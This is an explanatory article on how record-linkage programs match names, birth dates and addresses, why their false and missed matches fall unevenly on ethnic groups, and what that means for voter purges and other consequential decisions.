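# Unequal error rates when AI agents match records and identities for consequential decisions

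## How does a computer decide that two records belong to the same person?

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records refer to the same person or thing. Computer scientists also call it entity resolution or entity matching. Election offices use it to find voters who have moved away, banks to check customers against sanctions lists, hospitals to assemble a patient's history, and insurers and landlords to look up an applicant's past. The records rarely share a reliable ID number for each person, so a program has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. But people move and change their names, clerks make typing errors, and strangers can share some of the same details. The resulting matching errors affect some groups more than others. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, are beginning to match records and act on the results.

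In an invented example, Indiana's voter roll lists a David R. Johnson, born on 14 March 1971, at an address in Indianapolis. Another state's roll lists a David T. Johnson with the same date of birth, an address in that state and a more recent registration. If they are the same man, he has moved and his Indiana registration is out of date, but if they are two men, cancelling it takes the vote from someone who never left. Indiana's Act 442 let officials cancel a registration immediately if a database match reached a certain level of confidence, and made no provision for contacting the voter, according to Justia's *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019). A federal appeals court found that the act conflicted with the National Voter Registration Act. Under the federal rule, according to Justia's *Common Cause Indiana v. Sullivan* (2021), a state must either hear from the voter directly or send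 a notice and wait through two federal general elections before cancelling.

### Cleaning, blocking and comparing

A linkage program starts by making the records comparable. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) lists a dozen routine cleaning steps, including these: put all text in one case, strip punctuation, unify date formats, look for swapped days and months, catch dates that a system filled in by default (1/1/1900), and identify nicknames. Two other steps on the list, removing suffixes such as "Jnr" and ignoring middle initials, matter a good deal for the Johnsons. Both make sense when one clerk recorded the suffix or initial and another left it out. But here, dropping the initial removes the only difference between the two records apart from the address.

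*Matching and Record Linkage*, Winkler's 1993 guide from the US Census Bureau, gives a similar example. "John K Smith, Jr" and "John Smith" both live on Rural Route 1. "John Smith" may be Junior himself, his father or his grandfather, and the names alone are not enough to tell which. Winkler considers parsing, the splitting of a name or address into its parts, the most crucial step, because a program cannot compare surnames that it has not located. Some of this is guesswork. Standardising "Bobbie" to "Robert" helps in some cases but introduces an error when Bobbie is short for Roberta.

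The program next applies a first filter, called blocking, to pick the few record pairs it will compare. Two lists of 300,000 businesses make 90 billion possible pairs, but Winkler notes that only 30 million remain if the program looks only at pairs with the same ZIP code. In *Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data*, Karr, Taylor and colleagues (2019) linked 69,523 hospital patients to 176,154 outpatients of an affiliated medical practice. Blocking on date of birth cut 12.2 billion pairs to 400,490. If blocking excludes a true match, the program cannot recover it, however high it would have scored. When Winkler tested blocking rules on lists of petroleum sellers, the best two rules together still lost 15.1 percent of the known matches with similar names and addresses, and adding another rule reduced the loss to 3.7 percent. A program will compare the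 Johnsons if it blocks on birth date, but not if it blocks on ZIP code.

The program then compares each surviving pair field by field. The simplest test is exact agreement, character by character. Rules that demand exact agreement on a whole set of fields seldom join strangers but miss many true matches, as *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains, since any typing error or blank can break the agreement. Softer comparisons give partial credit:

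- Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. "Steele" becomes "Steel" with one deletion, and Sayers and colleagues divide by the longer length to get a similarity of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.
- The Jaro measure averages three fractions: the share of the first string's characters that have a counterpart in the second, the same share the other way round, and the share of those common characters that stand in the same order. Winkler's extension adds a bonus for a shared beginning. "Steele" and "Steel" get 0.94 from Jaro and 0.97 from Jaro-Winkler.
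- Phonetic codes group names by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter and turns later consonants into digits, so both spellings become S340. Sayers and colleagues caution that the designers of such codes had anglicised names in mind, and that their fit elsewhere is less clear.

Partial credit for near matches is hard to get right. With exact comparison, the four software packages that Karr and colleagues tried all ranked the same 30,536 pairs highest. With inexact comparison, the share of true matches in the top-ranked group ranged from 0.04 percent to 93 percent, depending on the package and its settings.

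### Scoring the pair

How should a program add up agreement on a birthday and disagreement on an initial? The standard answer dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned earlier practical work by Howard Newcombe into a mathematical model. It needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when the two records are one person's.
- u is the chance that the field agrees when they are not.

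Sayers and colleagues read m as a measure of data quality. If clerks enter sex wrongly in 20 percent of the records in each file, two records of the same person agree on sex only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). The other probability, u, is the chance that records of two different people agree by coincidence. For birth month, it is about one in twelve.

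A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's match score. A field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A field that is blank in either record adds zero. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* gives the same two formulas, so the arithmetic has hardly changed in half a century. Because the logarithms are base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

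Real values exist for most of the fields in the Johnson pair. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) gives values for birth dates and postcodes in English hospital records. For names, Karr and colleagues used a common software default, which sets m at 0.95 and u at one divided by the number of different values in the file. Their outpatient file held 27,232 first names and 60,014 surnames. Applying the same default to the 26 possible initials gives the remaining values. Because this set mixes values from two countries, it is only an illustration, and election offices should not use it.

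| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | agrees | 0.95 | 1/27,232 | +14.7 |
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 1/60,014 | +15.8 |
| Day of birth | agrees | 0.95 | 0.03226 | +4.9 |
| Month of birth | agrees | 0.94 | 0.08333 | +3.5 |
| Year of birth | agrees | 0.91 | 0.05 | +4.2 |
| Middle initial | disagrees | 0.95 | 1/26 | −4.3 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.68 | 0.00001 | −1.6 |
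| Total (from unrounded weights) | | | | +37.1 |

That is a high score, given that Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, using somewhat different fields, accepted pairs above 21.5. The different address barely lowers the score because even one person's records often disagree on address, since people move and hospitals leave postcodes blank. The names supply more than two thirds of the positive points.

But those name weights are wrong for a Johnson, because setting u at one in 60,014 treats every surname as equally common. If one person in 100 has this surname and three in 100 have this first name, agreement on the surname is worth 6.6 points and agreement on the first name 5.0. The total then drops from 37.1 to 18.2, which moves the same pair of records from well above the hospital cut-off to below it. If the cleaning routine also drops the middle initial, as many do, the penalty of 4.3 disappears,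 the score rises to 22.5, and the two records match again.

Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give a rarer name a larger weight. In Winkler's example, agreement on "Vijayan" should count for more than agreement on "Smith". Adjusting for name frequency still matters in current systems. In *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) planted realistic errors in copies of North Carolina voter records and linked the copies back to the originals. With errors spread evenly over the voters, the program attached 0.98 percent of records to the wrong person when it adjusted for name frequency and 1.87 percent when it did not. It missed about a fifth of the true matches either way.

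Adding up weights also assumes that, among pairs of different people, agreement in one field does not make agreement in another more likely, and that the same is true of errors among true matches. This assumption is often false. Sayers and colleagues point out that records that agree on postcode tend to agree on street too, so the sum counts the same evidence twice. Winkler cites a 1993 analysis by Thibaudeau, which found only moderate departures from the assumption among true matches but dramatic ones among pairs of different people, such as spouses or siblings living at the same address.

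The same households make it harder for a program to estimate m and u from the data. Nobody usually knows which pairs are true matches, so the program looks for two clusters of pairs, most often with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. Winkler reports that when the records include both names and addresses, the clusters tend to be pairs that share an address and pairs that do not. Because different people in a household share an address, these clusters are a poor guide to which records belong to the same person.

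Splink, an open-source linkage program from the UK Ministry of Justice, uses the same sum but starts with an extra term, log2(λ/(1−λ)), where λ is the chance that two records picked at random belong to the same person. In large files, λ is tiny and this term is very negative, because more comparisons create more chances for records to agree by coincidence.

Indiana wrote a cruder score into its statute. The version that FindLaw reproduces gives 25 points for the same date of birth, 15 each for first and last name, 5 each for middle name and suffix, 10 for street address, 5 for ZIP code, 10 for the last four digits of the Social Security number, 40 for the full number, and 50 for an Indiana driver's licence or identity card number. Two records need 75 points to count as a match. The Johnsons get 55, so the statute rightly doesn't match them. But a common surname like Johnson earns as many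 points as a rarer one like Vijayan, and conflicting middle names subtract nothing, so the score treats "R against T" the same as "R against blank". A voter who has moved to a new street address and ZIP code can reach 75 without a matching full Social Security, licence or identity card number only if the middle name, suffix and last four Social Security digits all match too.

### Two thresholds, and the people in between

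A program turns a score into a decision using a match threshold, the score above which a pair counts as a match. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper one, does not link pairs below the lower one, and leaves those in the review zone between them for a person to decide. To set the thresholds, they ranked every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement by its ratio m/u. They declared patterns links from the highest ratio down until the expected rate of false matches reached the limit the office would tolerate, and declared non-links from the lowest ratio up until the expected rate of missed matches reached its own limit. They proved that no other rule using the same comparisons, at the same two error rates, leaves fewer pairs undecided.

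The proof is useful, but it depends on m and u being accurate, as Winkler stresses. It also concerns error rates over all pairs combined, so a rule can be optimal in this sense and still make most of its mistakes on one part of the population.

In practice, people set the cut-offs by eye. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues looked at a histogram of scores, tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, reviewed the kinds of pairs each would add, and settled on 21.5. Resnick (2017) complains that the placement of both cut-offs comes down to human judgment.

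Reviewing uncertain matches by hand takes a lot of work. Winkler recounts that the Census Bureau searched a mailing list of six million records for duplicates for its 1987 farm census. The computer settled 6.6 percent of the records as duplicates and sent another 28.9 percent to clerks, who spent 14,000 hours on them. By 1992, with software built on the Fellegi-Sunter model, the computer found 12.8 percent on its own, and the clerks needed 6,500 hours. A better score therefore leaves clerks less to review, but it is less certain that they improve on the score. Resnick doubts that a reviewer who brings no new information can do better than the pair's weight. The Johnsons support this view, since a clerk looking at the seven fields in the table can only guess. A signature would help, and the Indiana statute requires a county that relies on another state's written information to have a copy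 of the voter's signed application from that state.

Indiana also put human review at an unusual point in the process. State officials told the court in *Defendants Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) that pairs scoring 75 points or more go to a county official, who decides whether the records match. By that account, a person checks the apparent matches, where a mistake would cause someone to lose their registration, but nobody checks the doubtful pairs that score below 75.

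Once the system decides that two records match, it merges them by joining the records or copying a fact from one to the other. *Quality assessment in data linkage*, by Doidge, Christen and Harron, describes how one person's records can end up split among several apparent people, or several people's records merged into one. A record that mixes several people is especially awkward because later searches start from it.

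### Counting the mistakes

A false match links records of two different people, while a missed match fails to link two records of the same person. Both errors can be counted in the hospital data of Karr and colleagues, who used the medical record number to check whether two records belonged to the same person. Their strictest rule linked two records only if first name, surname, gender and date of birth all agreed exactly. The bottom row of the table below is calculated from the sensitivity they report.

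| | Same record number | Different record number |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 29,727 | 809 |
| Not linked | about 3,130 | about 366,800 |

The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the program wrongly links, here 809 out of roughly 367,600, or 0.2 percent. The missed match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to link, here 9.5 percent. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, here 29,727 out of 30,536, or 97.4 percent. The remaining 2.6 percent is the chance that a person the program flags is the wrong person.

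Precision is the most useful figure for people affected by the matching. The false match rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted in the denominator. Dividing the same 809 errors by all 12.2 billion possible pairs, instead of the 400,490 left after blocking, would give a rate of about seven in a hundred million. Doidge and colleagues consider specificity, which is one minus the false match rate, less informative for this reason. Studies also differ in their terms and measures. Doidge and colleagues use "rate of false links" for one minus precision, and Lam and colleagues count errors per record instead of per pair, so a "false match rate" from one study may not be comparable with one from another.

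Staff examined 86 of the 809 by hand, and nearly all seemed to be one person with two different record numbers, or with a number missing. The hospitals had originally used a linkage program to assign the shared numbers. Agreement on full name, gender and birth date was therefore even more reliable in these files than 97.4 percent suggests. However, these patients came from neighbouring, affiliated institutions, where a second record in the same name probably does belong to the same patient. That is a less safe assumption when comparing the voter rolls of two states.

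Whether a false match or a missed match does more harm depends on how the match is used. In a voter purge or a watchlist check, a false match harms a bystander: the David Johnson who stayed in Indianapolis loses his registration, or a traveller misses a flight because of a namesake. A missed match there leaves a duplicate on the roll or lets a listed person through, which may be serious but doesn't single out an innocent person. In benefit claims and medical records, a missed match is usually more harmful, because the claimant's years of contributions are filed under another spelling or the doctor never sees the allergy. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that the algorithm linking English hospital admissions missed 8.6 percent of true matches in the records from 1998 to 2003, though well under 1 percent in recent years. The same agency can make both mistakes. A welfare office may stop a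 claimant's payment because it failed to link her to proof of eligibility, which is a missed match, or because it linked her to a stranger's death certificate, which is a false one.

### A correct link to an outdated record

Systems wrongly flag some people without making a linkage error, because they find the right person's record but a field in it is out of date (a stale attribute). Citizenship is an obvious example. States check voters against SAVE, a federal system for verifying immigration status. PolitiFact cites an investigation by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune which found that SAVE does not always show when somebody has become a citizen. The Department of Homeland Security had to correct information it had sent to several states after SAVE misidentified voters as noncitizens.

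The two failures look identical to the voter, but they need different repairs. Raising the match threshold protects David Johnson from being confused with his namesake. It doesn't help a woman who took the citizenship oath last spring, because her name, birth date and immigration number all agree and her score is already as high as it can go. She needs a more current source, an official who checks the date of the entry, or a letter asking whether she is a citizen. Old data can also cause linkage errors when the program matches on the outdated field. A former address or a maiden name lowers the score and may produce a missed match.

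Researchers have to take care to distinguish linkage mistakes from records that have gone out of date. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) measures how quickly stored lists of who lives with whom become inaccurate, using North Carolina voter rolls from 2008 to 2026. It starts with assignments that exactly match the voter file, so any later disagreement with the file cannot come from an initial linkage mistake. The voter file also contains outdated listings, and correcting for them lowered the study's measure of how current the assignments were after two years by 0.085 to 0.135 for the lists built in 2016.

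### What a matching agent adds

The program described so far takes two files and returns scores. People choose the files, fields and threshold beforehand, and people or a separate system decide what a score of 18 or 37 leads to. A matching agent is an AI system that searches for records, judges whether they belong to one person, and can act on the result. Given the Johnson pair, it might look for a property deed in Indianapolis, decide how much a different middle initial matters, and then draft the cancellation or send it. Sending it is an adverse action, one that harms the person matched, such as a removal from the roll, a frozen account or a stopped benefit. A scoring program can supply the grounds for an adverse action, but it cannot look for more evidence or take the action itself.

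## Why do matching errors fall more heavily on some groups?

A linkage program applies the same calculation to everyone's records, but it works best for people with an uncommon surname that clerks always spell the same way, a known birth date and a settled address. Immigrants, members of some ethnic minorities, women who change their names at marriage and tenants who move often are less likely to have all of these. Some of these differences cause false matches by making different people's records look alike, some cause missed matches by making one person's records look different, and several do both.

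### Surnames that many people share

Suppose a bank customer and a person on a watchlist are both called Maria Garcia and were both born in 1985. They could easily be different people. If both were called Maria Wojtowicz, a less common name, the match would be much stronger evidence that they were the same person. A program that gives the two shared names equal weight will produce more false matches among people called Garcia.

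Many programs give agreement on a common name the same weight as agreement on a rare one, because they use one average value of u, the chance that two different people agree on a field. In a toy example from Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments*, 77 of 190 possible pairs share a first name, so u is about 0.41 for every first name in the file, common or rare. Fellegi and Sunter had a formula for weighting names by rarity, but the widely used basic version of their model leaves it out. *A simple two-step procedure using the Fellegi-Sunter model* (2021) points out that this version classifies a pair the same way whether the records agree on a rare value or a common one.

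Real surname counts show the size of the mistake. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* counts 2,442,977 people named Smith and 1,166,120 named Garcia, and lists only names with at least 100 bearers. The table below assumes, for illustration, that two random people share a surname one time in 1,500. It keeps m at 0.95, as in the Johnson example.

| Both records have the surname | Chance that a stranger has it | Weight from average u | Adjustment | Corrected weight |
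|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 1 in 121 | +10.5 | −3.6 | +6.8 |
| Garcia | 1 in 253 | +10.5 | −2.6 | +7.9 |
| A name with 100 bearers | 1 in 3 million | +10.5 | +10.9 | +21.4 |

The Smith row differs by 0.1 because of rounding. The correction in the fourth column, called a term-frequency adjustment, equals log2(average u ÷ frequency of this surname), so it is negative for common names and positive for rare ones. The program can calculate it by counting the names in the file, without knowing which pairs are true matches. Using the average u for every surname overstates the odds of a match about twelvefold when two records share "Smith" and understates them about two-thousandfold when they share the rare name.

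The adjustment can cause a system to miss true matches for people with common names. If a Smith really has moved, the correct match scores 3.6 points lower and may fall below the match threshold. Without more evidence, such as a middle name or an ID number, the adjustment prevents some false matches among Smiths but also rejects some true ones.

Surnames are less concentrated among White Americans than in other groups. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), the ten most common surnames among people who are White and no other race or origin cover 4.4 percent of them, the lowest share of any group. Liu and Frasincar's *FairNM* cites reports that Korea has only 288 surnames and that 433 million people share the five most common Chinese surnames.

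Even adjusted weights can overstate the evidence, because first names and surnames are correlated. Splink's example is "Mohammed Khan", a fairly common full name made of two names that are each uncommon in the file. The same applies to Maria Garcia. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) reports that 91 percent of people named Garcia are Hispanic. At that share, about one in 48 of the roughly 50 million Hispanic residents in 2010 was a Garcia, compared with one in 253 people nationally. A stranger who shares the first name Maria is more likely than average to be Hispanic, so once the first name has matched, a matching surname adds less than 7.9 points. It would add 5.5 if the stranger were certainly Hispanic. Splink's suggested remedy is to compare the full name as a single field, with its own frequency.

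A plain term-frequency adjustment can also give too much weight to shared misspellings. If two records both have the first name "Siohban", both are most likely misspellings of "Siobhan", but the adjustment would treat the spelling as a very rare name and count it as strong evidence that the records match. Splink lets users limit this by setting a minimum frequency.

### Names with more than one written form

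Romanisation, which means writing a name from another script in Latin letters, can give one surname several spellings. A man who is Wei Zhang in his passport may be Wei Chang in an older file, because the two spellings come from different systems for romanising Mandarin. The surnames differ only in their first letter, so Jaro-Winkler gives no bonus for a shared beginning, Soundex produces two different codes, and a blocking rule that uses the first letter prevents the pair from being compared. Romanisation can cause missed matches in these ways, and it can also cause false matches by turning surnames written with different Chinese characters into the same "Li".

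Short names make the problem worse. "Li" and "Lee" can be spellings of the same surname, but they differ by two edits out of three letters, so their similarity is 0.33. One wrong letter lowers the similarity to 0.5 for "Li" but only to 0.9 for "Montgomery". An early test for bias, *Identifying Bias in Name Matching Tasks* (Karakasidis and Pitoura, 2019), found that popular algorithms performed worse on names of Asian origin and attributed this to name length.

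Name length may not be the main cause everywhere. In the North Carolina voter file, Lam and colleagues found that first names averaged 5.89 letters among Asian voters and 5.95 among White voters. But Asian voters' first names varied more in length and more often consisted of several words.

Programs that compare names field by field also rely on everyone having one first name and one surname, in that order. Baofang Jin may appear elsewhere as Jin Baofang, because the surname comes first in Chinese names. The program compares "Baofang" with "Jin" twice, and both fields disagree. With the default weights from the Johnson table, two agreements worth 30.5 points become two disagreements worth −8.6, so the program almost certainly misses the true match. When Liu and Frasincar built their test data, they had to guess from the pattern of vowels which part of some Chinese and Korean names was the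 surname.

María García López has two surnames, one from each parent. One clerk may enter both, another may record García as a middle name, and a third may keep only García, so a program may fail to match her records. If an office shortens every name to one surname to fix this, she will have the same name as many other María Garcías, which creates false matches. A program may also miss a match when one record omits a particle, such as the "Al" in Omar Al-Masri. With the hyphen removed, "Almasri" and "Masri" have an edit similarity of 0.71 and begin with different letters.

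Comparing names more flexibly helps avoid missed matches. Liu and Frasincar's program splits names into words and looks for the best pairing of those words, in any order. It scores "Ahmed Mohammed Ahmad" against "Ahmad Achmed" at 0.92, while ordinary edit distance gives 0.45. The higher score is right if both names belong to one man, but where fathers, sons and cousins share a small set of names, the same flexibility can merge relatives' records.

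If Emily Novak becomes Emily Fischer when she marries, string comparison can't link her two surnames, and a program without her maiden name or an ID number is likely to miss the match. In *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results*, Lam, Ziyad and colleagues (2024) followed North Carolina voters through annual snapshots and found 485,807 surname changes, compared with 124,009 first-name changes. According to later error profiles by Lam and colleagues, 94 percent of surname changes among White voters took five or more edits, which looks more like replacing a name than mistyping it. Among Hispanic voters, about 20 percent of the changes affected only the first or second half of the surname, compared with about 3 percent among White voters. This pattern would appear if people added or dropped one of two surnames.

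A name change rarely causes a false match by itself. But when an office lowers its matching threshold to link the records of women who changed their names when they married, it also falsely matches more records of different people who share a first name and birth date.

### Birth dates and addresses

Some people do not know their exact date of birth, and clerks often enter 1 January for them. Two refugees called Ahmad Rahimi may both have 1 January 1990 on file. With the hospital weights used for the Johnsons, agreement on day and month adds 8.4 points even though both values are placeholders, which makes a false match more likely. If one of the men later obtains a birth certificate with the real date, his old and new records will disagree, and the program may miss the match. Leaving the date blank avoids the false agreement but also makes a missed match more likely, because the records lose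 the 12.6 points that agreement on a full birth date would have added.

This problem also affects people who aren't immigrants. *Black–White Disparities in Adult Mortality* (Lariscy, 2016) explains that many older Black Americans were born before every state required birth registration, and that some misreport their age.

Frequent moves barely lower the score, as with the Johnsons. But if Tasha Brown has had three addresses in two years, a program that only compares records with the same postcode will miss the match between her old and new records. A shared address can also cause false matches. Agreement on postcode adds 16 points at the hospital weights, whether the address is a farmhouse or a shelter with hundreds of residents. Two different men called José Martínez who stayed at the same shelter would get the full 16 points.

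### The North Carolina simulation

A group may have more missed matches because the program handles the forms of its names badly, which Lam and colleagues call "mechanism", or because its records contain more errors, which they call "exposure". They designed a simulation to separate the two.

*Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods* (Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues, 2026) is a July abstract of work also reported in a full paper in January. The abstract describes 8.7 million North Carolina voter records, three kinds of corruption and three linkage methods, but is ambiguous about what the team held fixed. It mentions an overall false negative rate (the missed match rate) of 20 percent and a comparison of groups' false match rates, but then mostly reports gaps in missed matches. According to the full paper, the team set the thresholds to bring the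 overall missed match rate close to 20 percent, then compared both kinds of error between groups. For that paper, they ran the linkage on an extract of 848,566 records, about a tenth of the number in the abstract.

The team took real name changes from ten pairs of annual snapshots and noted how many letters changed, in what way, and where in the name. They used these patterns to damage 10 percent of first names and 10 percent of surnames in copies of the file, then tried to link each copy back to the original. There were three scenarios:

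- Every voter had the same chance of a damaged name, and the damage followed one pattern for everyone.
- Every ethnic group had the same rate of damage, but the damage followed that group's own pattern.
- The total damage stayed the same, but some groups got much more of it. About 1 percent of White voters' names were wrong, compared with over a third of first names and over two thirds of surnames among Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters.

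In the second scenario, which isolates the mechanism, the gaps were fairly small for most groups. With a term-frequency adjustment, the missed match rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for Hispanic voters than for White voters, but 1.1 points lower for Black voters and 2.5 points lower for Asian voters. The gaps were larger for Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters, at 11.3 points higher than for White voters, and for voters in the "Mixed" category, at 10.5 points higher. The lower rates for Black and Asian voters do not fit the July abstract's claim that White voters consistently had the lowest missed match rates.

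In the third scenario, the gaps became very large. The "name-feature model" in the table is the team's own method. It compares first names by features such as length, number of words and the ratio of vowels to consonants, and it uses term-frequency adjustment for surnames.

| Third scenario | Jaro-Winkler, no adjustment | Jaro-Winkler, adjusted | Name-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed matches, White | 2.6% | 15.3% | 18.1% |
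| Missed matches, Black | 15.8% | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Missed matches, Hispanic | 63.1% | 51.5% | 28.3% |
| Missed matches, Asian | 56.0% | 46.1% | 21.9% |
| Missed matches, Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 77.8% | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Missed matches, all voters | 10.8% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| False matches, all voters | 1.8% | 0.55% | 4.3% |

The paper reports that the term-frequency adjustment narrowed the gap in missed matches between Hispanic and White voters from 60.4 points to 36.3, but about half of that improvement came from more missed matches among White voters. Black voters also had more missed matches with the adjustment, and their gap with White voters narrowed only because the White rate rose more. The comparison isn't quite fair either, since the unadjusted method missed 10.8 percent of matches overall instead of the intended 20 percent.

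The name-feature model narrowed the gaps much further but produced more false matches. In the January tables, the overall false match rate rose from 0.55 to 4.3 percent, although the July abstract describes the increase as modest. The extra errors fell mostly on the groups that the model was meant to help. The false match rate was 14.7 percentage points higher for Hispanic voters than for White voters, and 35.2 points higher for Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters. A medical researcher might accept these errors to keep more minority patients in a study, but they would do serious harm if an election office relied on the matches to cancel registrations.

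The third scenario shows that unequal exposure to errors can produce enormous gaps between groups, but it doesn't measure how unequal exposure really is. The team chose the unequal error rates as a stress test and describes them as illustrative. Real surname changes in the file affected only 0.67 percent of voters a year. The extreme figures for Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters also result largely from how the team distributed the errors. The team gave this group the same baseline weight as White voters, but the weights divided a fixed number of errors between groups regardless of each group's size. The small Indigenous or Pacific Islander group therefore received 7.4 percent of the errors, almost as many as the large White group, which received 8.7 percent.

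The linkage also used little besides names, and a full birth date would recover many of these matches. But the blocking rules required the first three letters of the first name to agree, which excluded the hardest cases from the comparison.

With damage spread evenly and no term-frequency adjustment, false match rates were 0.9 percentage points lower for Hispanic voters and 1.6 points lower for Asian voters than for White voters. This conflicts with the simple explanation that groups with more shared surnames have more false matches. The result is probably because White voters make up most of the North Carolina file and so have the most potential namesakes in it. False matches depend on how common a name is in the file being searched, which can differ from how concentrated surnames are within an ethnic group.

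### Evidence from real linkages

In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues checked a Fellegi-Sunter program against human judgment in Indiana. They used 62,000 pairs of records from a statewide health network, newborn screening, the Social Security death file and a county health department. Two reviewers judged each pair, and a third settled the 3.9 percent on which they disagreed.

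Only the health network and newborn screening records included race. Across racial groups in these two datasets, precision ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. The share of true matches that the program found ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 according to the abstract, but from 0.58 to 0.99 according to the results section. The program therefore missed either 15 or 42 percent of true matches in the group where it did worst, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

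Most of the statistically significant differences reported in the study are between databases. Asian, Black and White patients all had worse results in newborn screening than in the health network. This is good evidence that database quality matters, but weaker evidence of a racial gap within any one database. The study's design could also hide such a gap. Barboi and colleagues counted a pair under a racial group only if both records stated the same race, which excluded people with missing or conflicting entries. They also ran the program separately within each group, whereas a working system normally runs once over everyone.

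The US National Death Index allows a much larger comparison. Government statisticians match National Health Interview Survey respondents to death records in the index to find out who has died. Lariscy studied respondents interviewed from 1986 to 2009 and followed until 2011, among whom this linkage identified 243,984 deaths. The most certain class of match requires agreement on at least eight digits of the Social Security number, as well as names and most other details. Among women identified as dead, 50.8 percent of Black women and 59.4 percent of White women were in this class. The figures were 54.1 percent for Black men and 65.8 percent for White men.

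These figures measure certainty, and a less certain match can still be correct. But for more of the Black respondents, whether they count as matched depends on where statisticians set the cut-off score. Lariscy tested the effect by moving the cut-offs for Black respondents by five points. At the standard cut-offs, the estimated death rate for Black women aged 45 to 64 was 1.77 times the rate for White women. The ratio was 2.02 with looser cut-offs and 1.66 with stricter ones. Lariscy suggests several reasons for the weaker matches, including that Black respondents less often gave their Social Security numbers, which separate true matches from false ones better than any other field.

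*Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends*, a study of the Swiss National Cohort, comes closer to measuring missed matches directly. It covered 487,730 deaths between 2001 and 2007. Among foreigners, 12.2 percent of deaths were not linked to a census record, compared with 4.7 percent among Swiss citizens. Some of the foreigners may have arrived after the 2000 census and so had no record to link.

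The studies disagree about the main cause of unequal errors. Karakasidis and Pitoura point to short names, Lam and colleagues to unequal exposure, and Barboi and colleagues to missing and inconsistent data. Liu and Frasincar tested 36,000 names from 12 language groups and found that weighting names by rarity improved fairness more than a special module for short names did, at least when the program had to find 98 percent of true matches. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Liu and Frasincar applied the same kinds of artificial error to every language, so their test could not detect unequal exposure, while Lam and colleagues built large differences in exposure into their third scenario. Together, the studies provide strong evidence that error rates differ between groups and that poor data is a large part of the reason, but much weaker evidence of how big the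 gap would be for any particular system.

### Equal error rates, different errors

Two groups can have the same share of faulty records but need different fixes. If 10 percent of the surnames in each group are wrong, one group's errors may be single-letter typos, which still get a high Jaro-Winkler similarity score, while the other's may be missing second surnames, which lower the score too much for a match. More accurate typing at the front desk would help the first group, but the second needs a program that can compare one surname with two.

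Two groups can also have similar total error rates but different mixes of false and missed matches. In the first North Carolina scenario, with damage spread evenly, the name-feature model's missed-match rate was 3.6 percentage points lower for Hispanic voters than for White voters, but its false-match rate was 2.0 points higher. When the two rates are added together, Hispanic voters seem slightly better off, with a total 1.6 points lower. But they would be worse off in a purge of the voter roll, where false matches cause the harm.

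Medical research has the same problem. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that false matches shrink the effects researchers estimate, while missed matches remove some groups from the data more than others.

Comparing groups on only one kind of error can hide a disparity, and so can adding the two kinds together. In the third scenario, the name-feature model missed nearly the same share of matches for Black voters (18.7 percent) and White voters (18.1 percent), but its false match rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for Black voters.

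## Why can a match that looks certain be the wrong person?

David R. Johnson and David T. Johnson are different people with the same first name, surname and full date of birth. Two random strangers would almost never share all three, so to a clerk looking at just these two records, the match seems close to proof that they belong to one person. But a linkage program compares millions or billions of pairs across whole files, so it will find many such coincidences.

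### How often namesakes share a birth date

Suppose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. Fifty people with the same full name form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), so the expected number of pairs with the same birth date is 1,225 ÷ 21,900, or about 0.06. Five hundred people form 124,750 pairs, and the expected number is about 5.7, so ten times as many people produce about a hundred times as many false matches.

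Most of the risk therefore comes from common names. A single name shared by 5,000 people would produce about 571 chance pairs, compared with a total of about 5.6 for 100 names shared by 50 people each.

Real namesakes share birth dates more often than they would if births were spread evenly over time. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found in *One Person, One Vote* that, among Americans who voted in 2012, those born in 1970 were more likely to have birthdays in autumn and on weekdays. People named June were often born in June, and people named Josefina on 19 March, the associated name day. Names also go in and out of fashion, which has a larger effect. Among 500 namesakes all born in the decade when their first name was popular, about 34 pairs would share a birth date, compared with 5.7 if their births were spread evenly over 60 years.

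Placeholder dates and clerical errors create further coincidences. In the same voter file, 14 percent of records had a birthday on the first of a month, about four times the share expected by chance. Seven states had suspiciously many pairs of voters who shared a name, birth date and address. Many of these pairs had different suffixes, such as "Jr." and "Sr.", so Goel and colleagues suspect that they were fathers and sons wrongly recorded with the same birth date.

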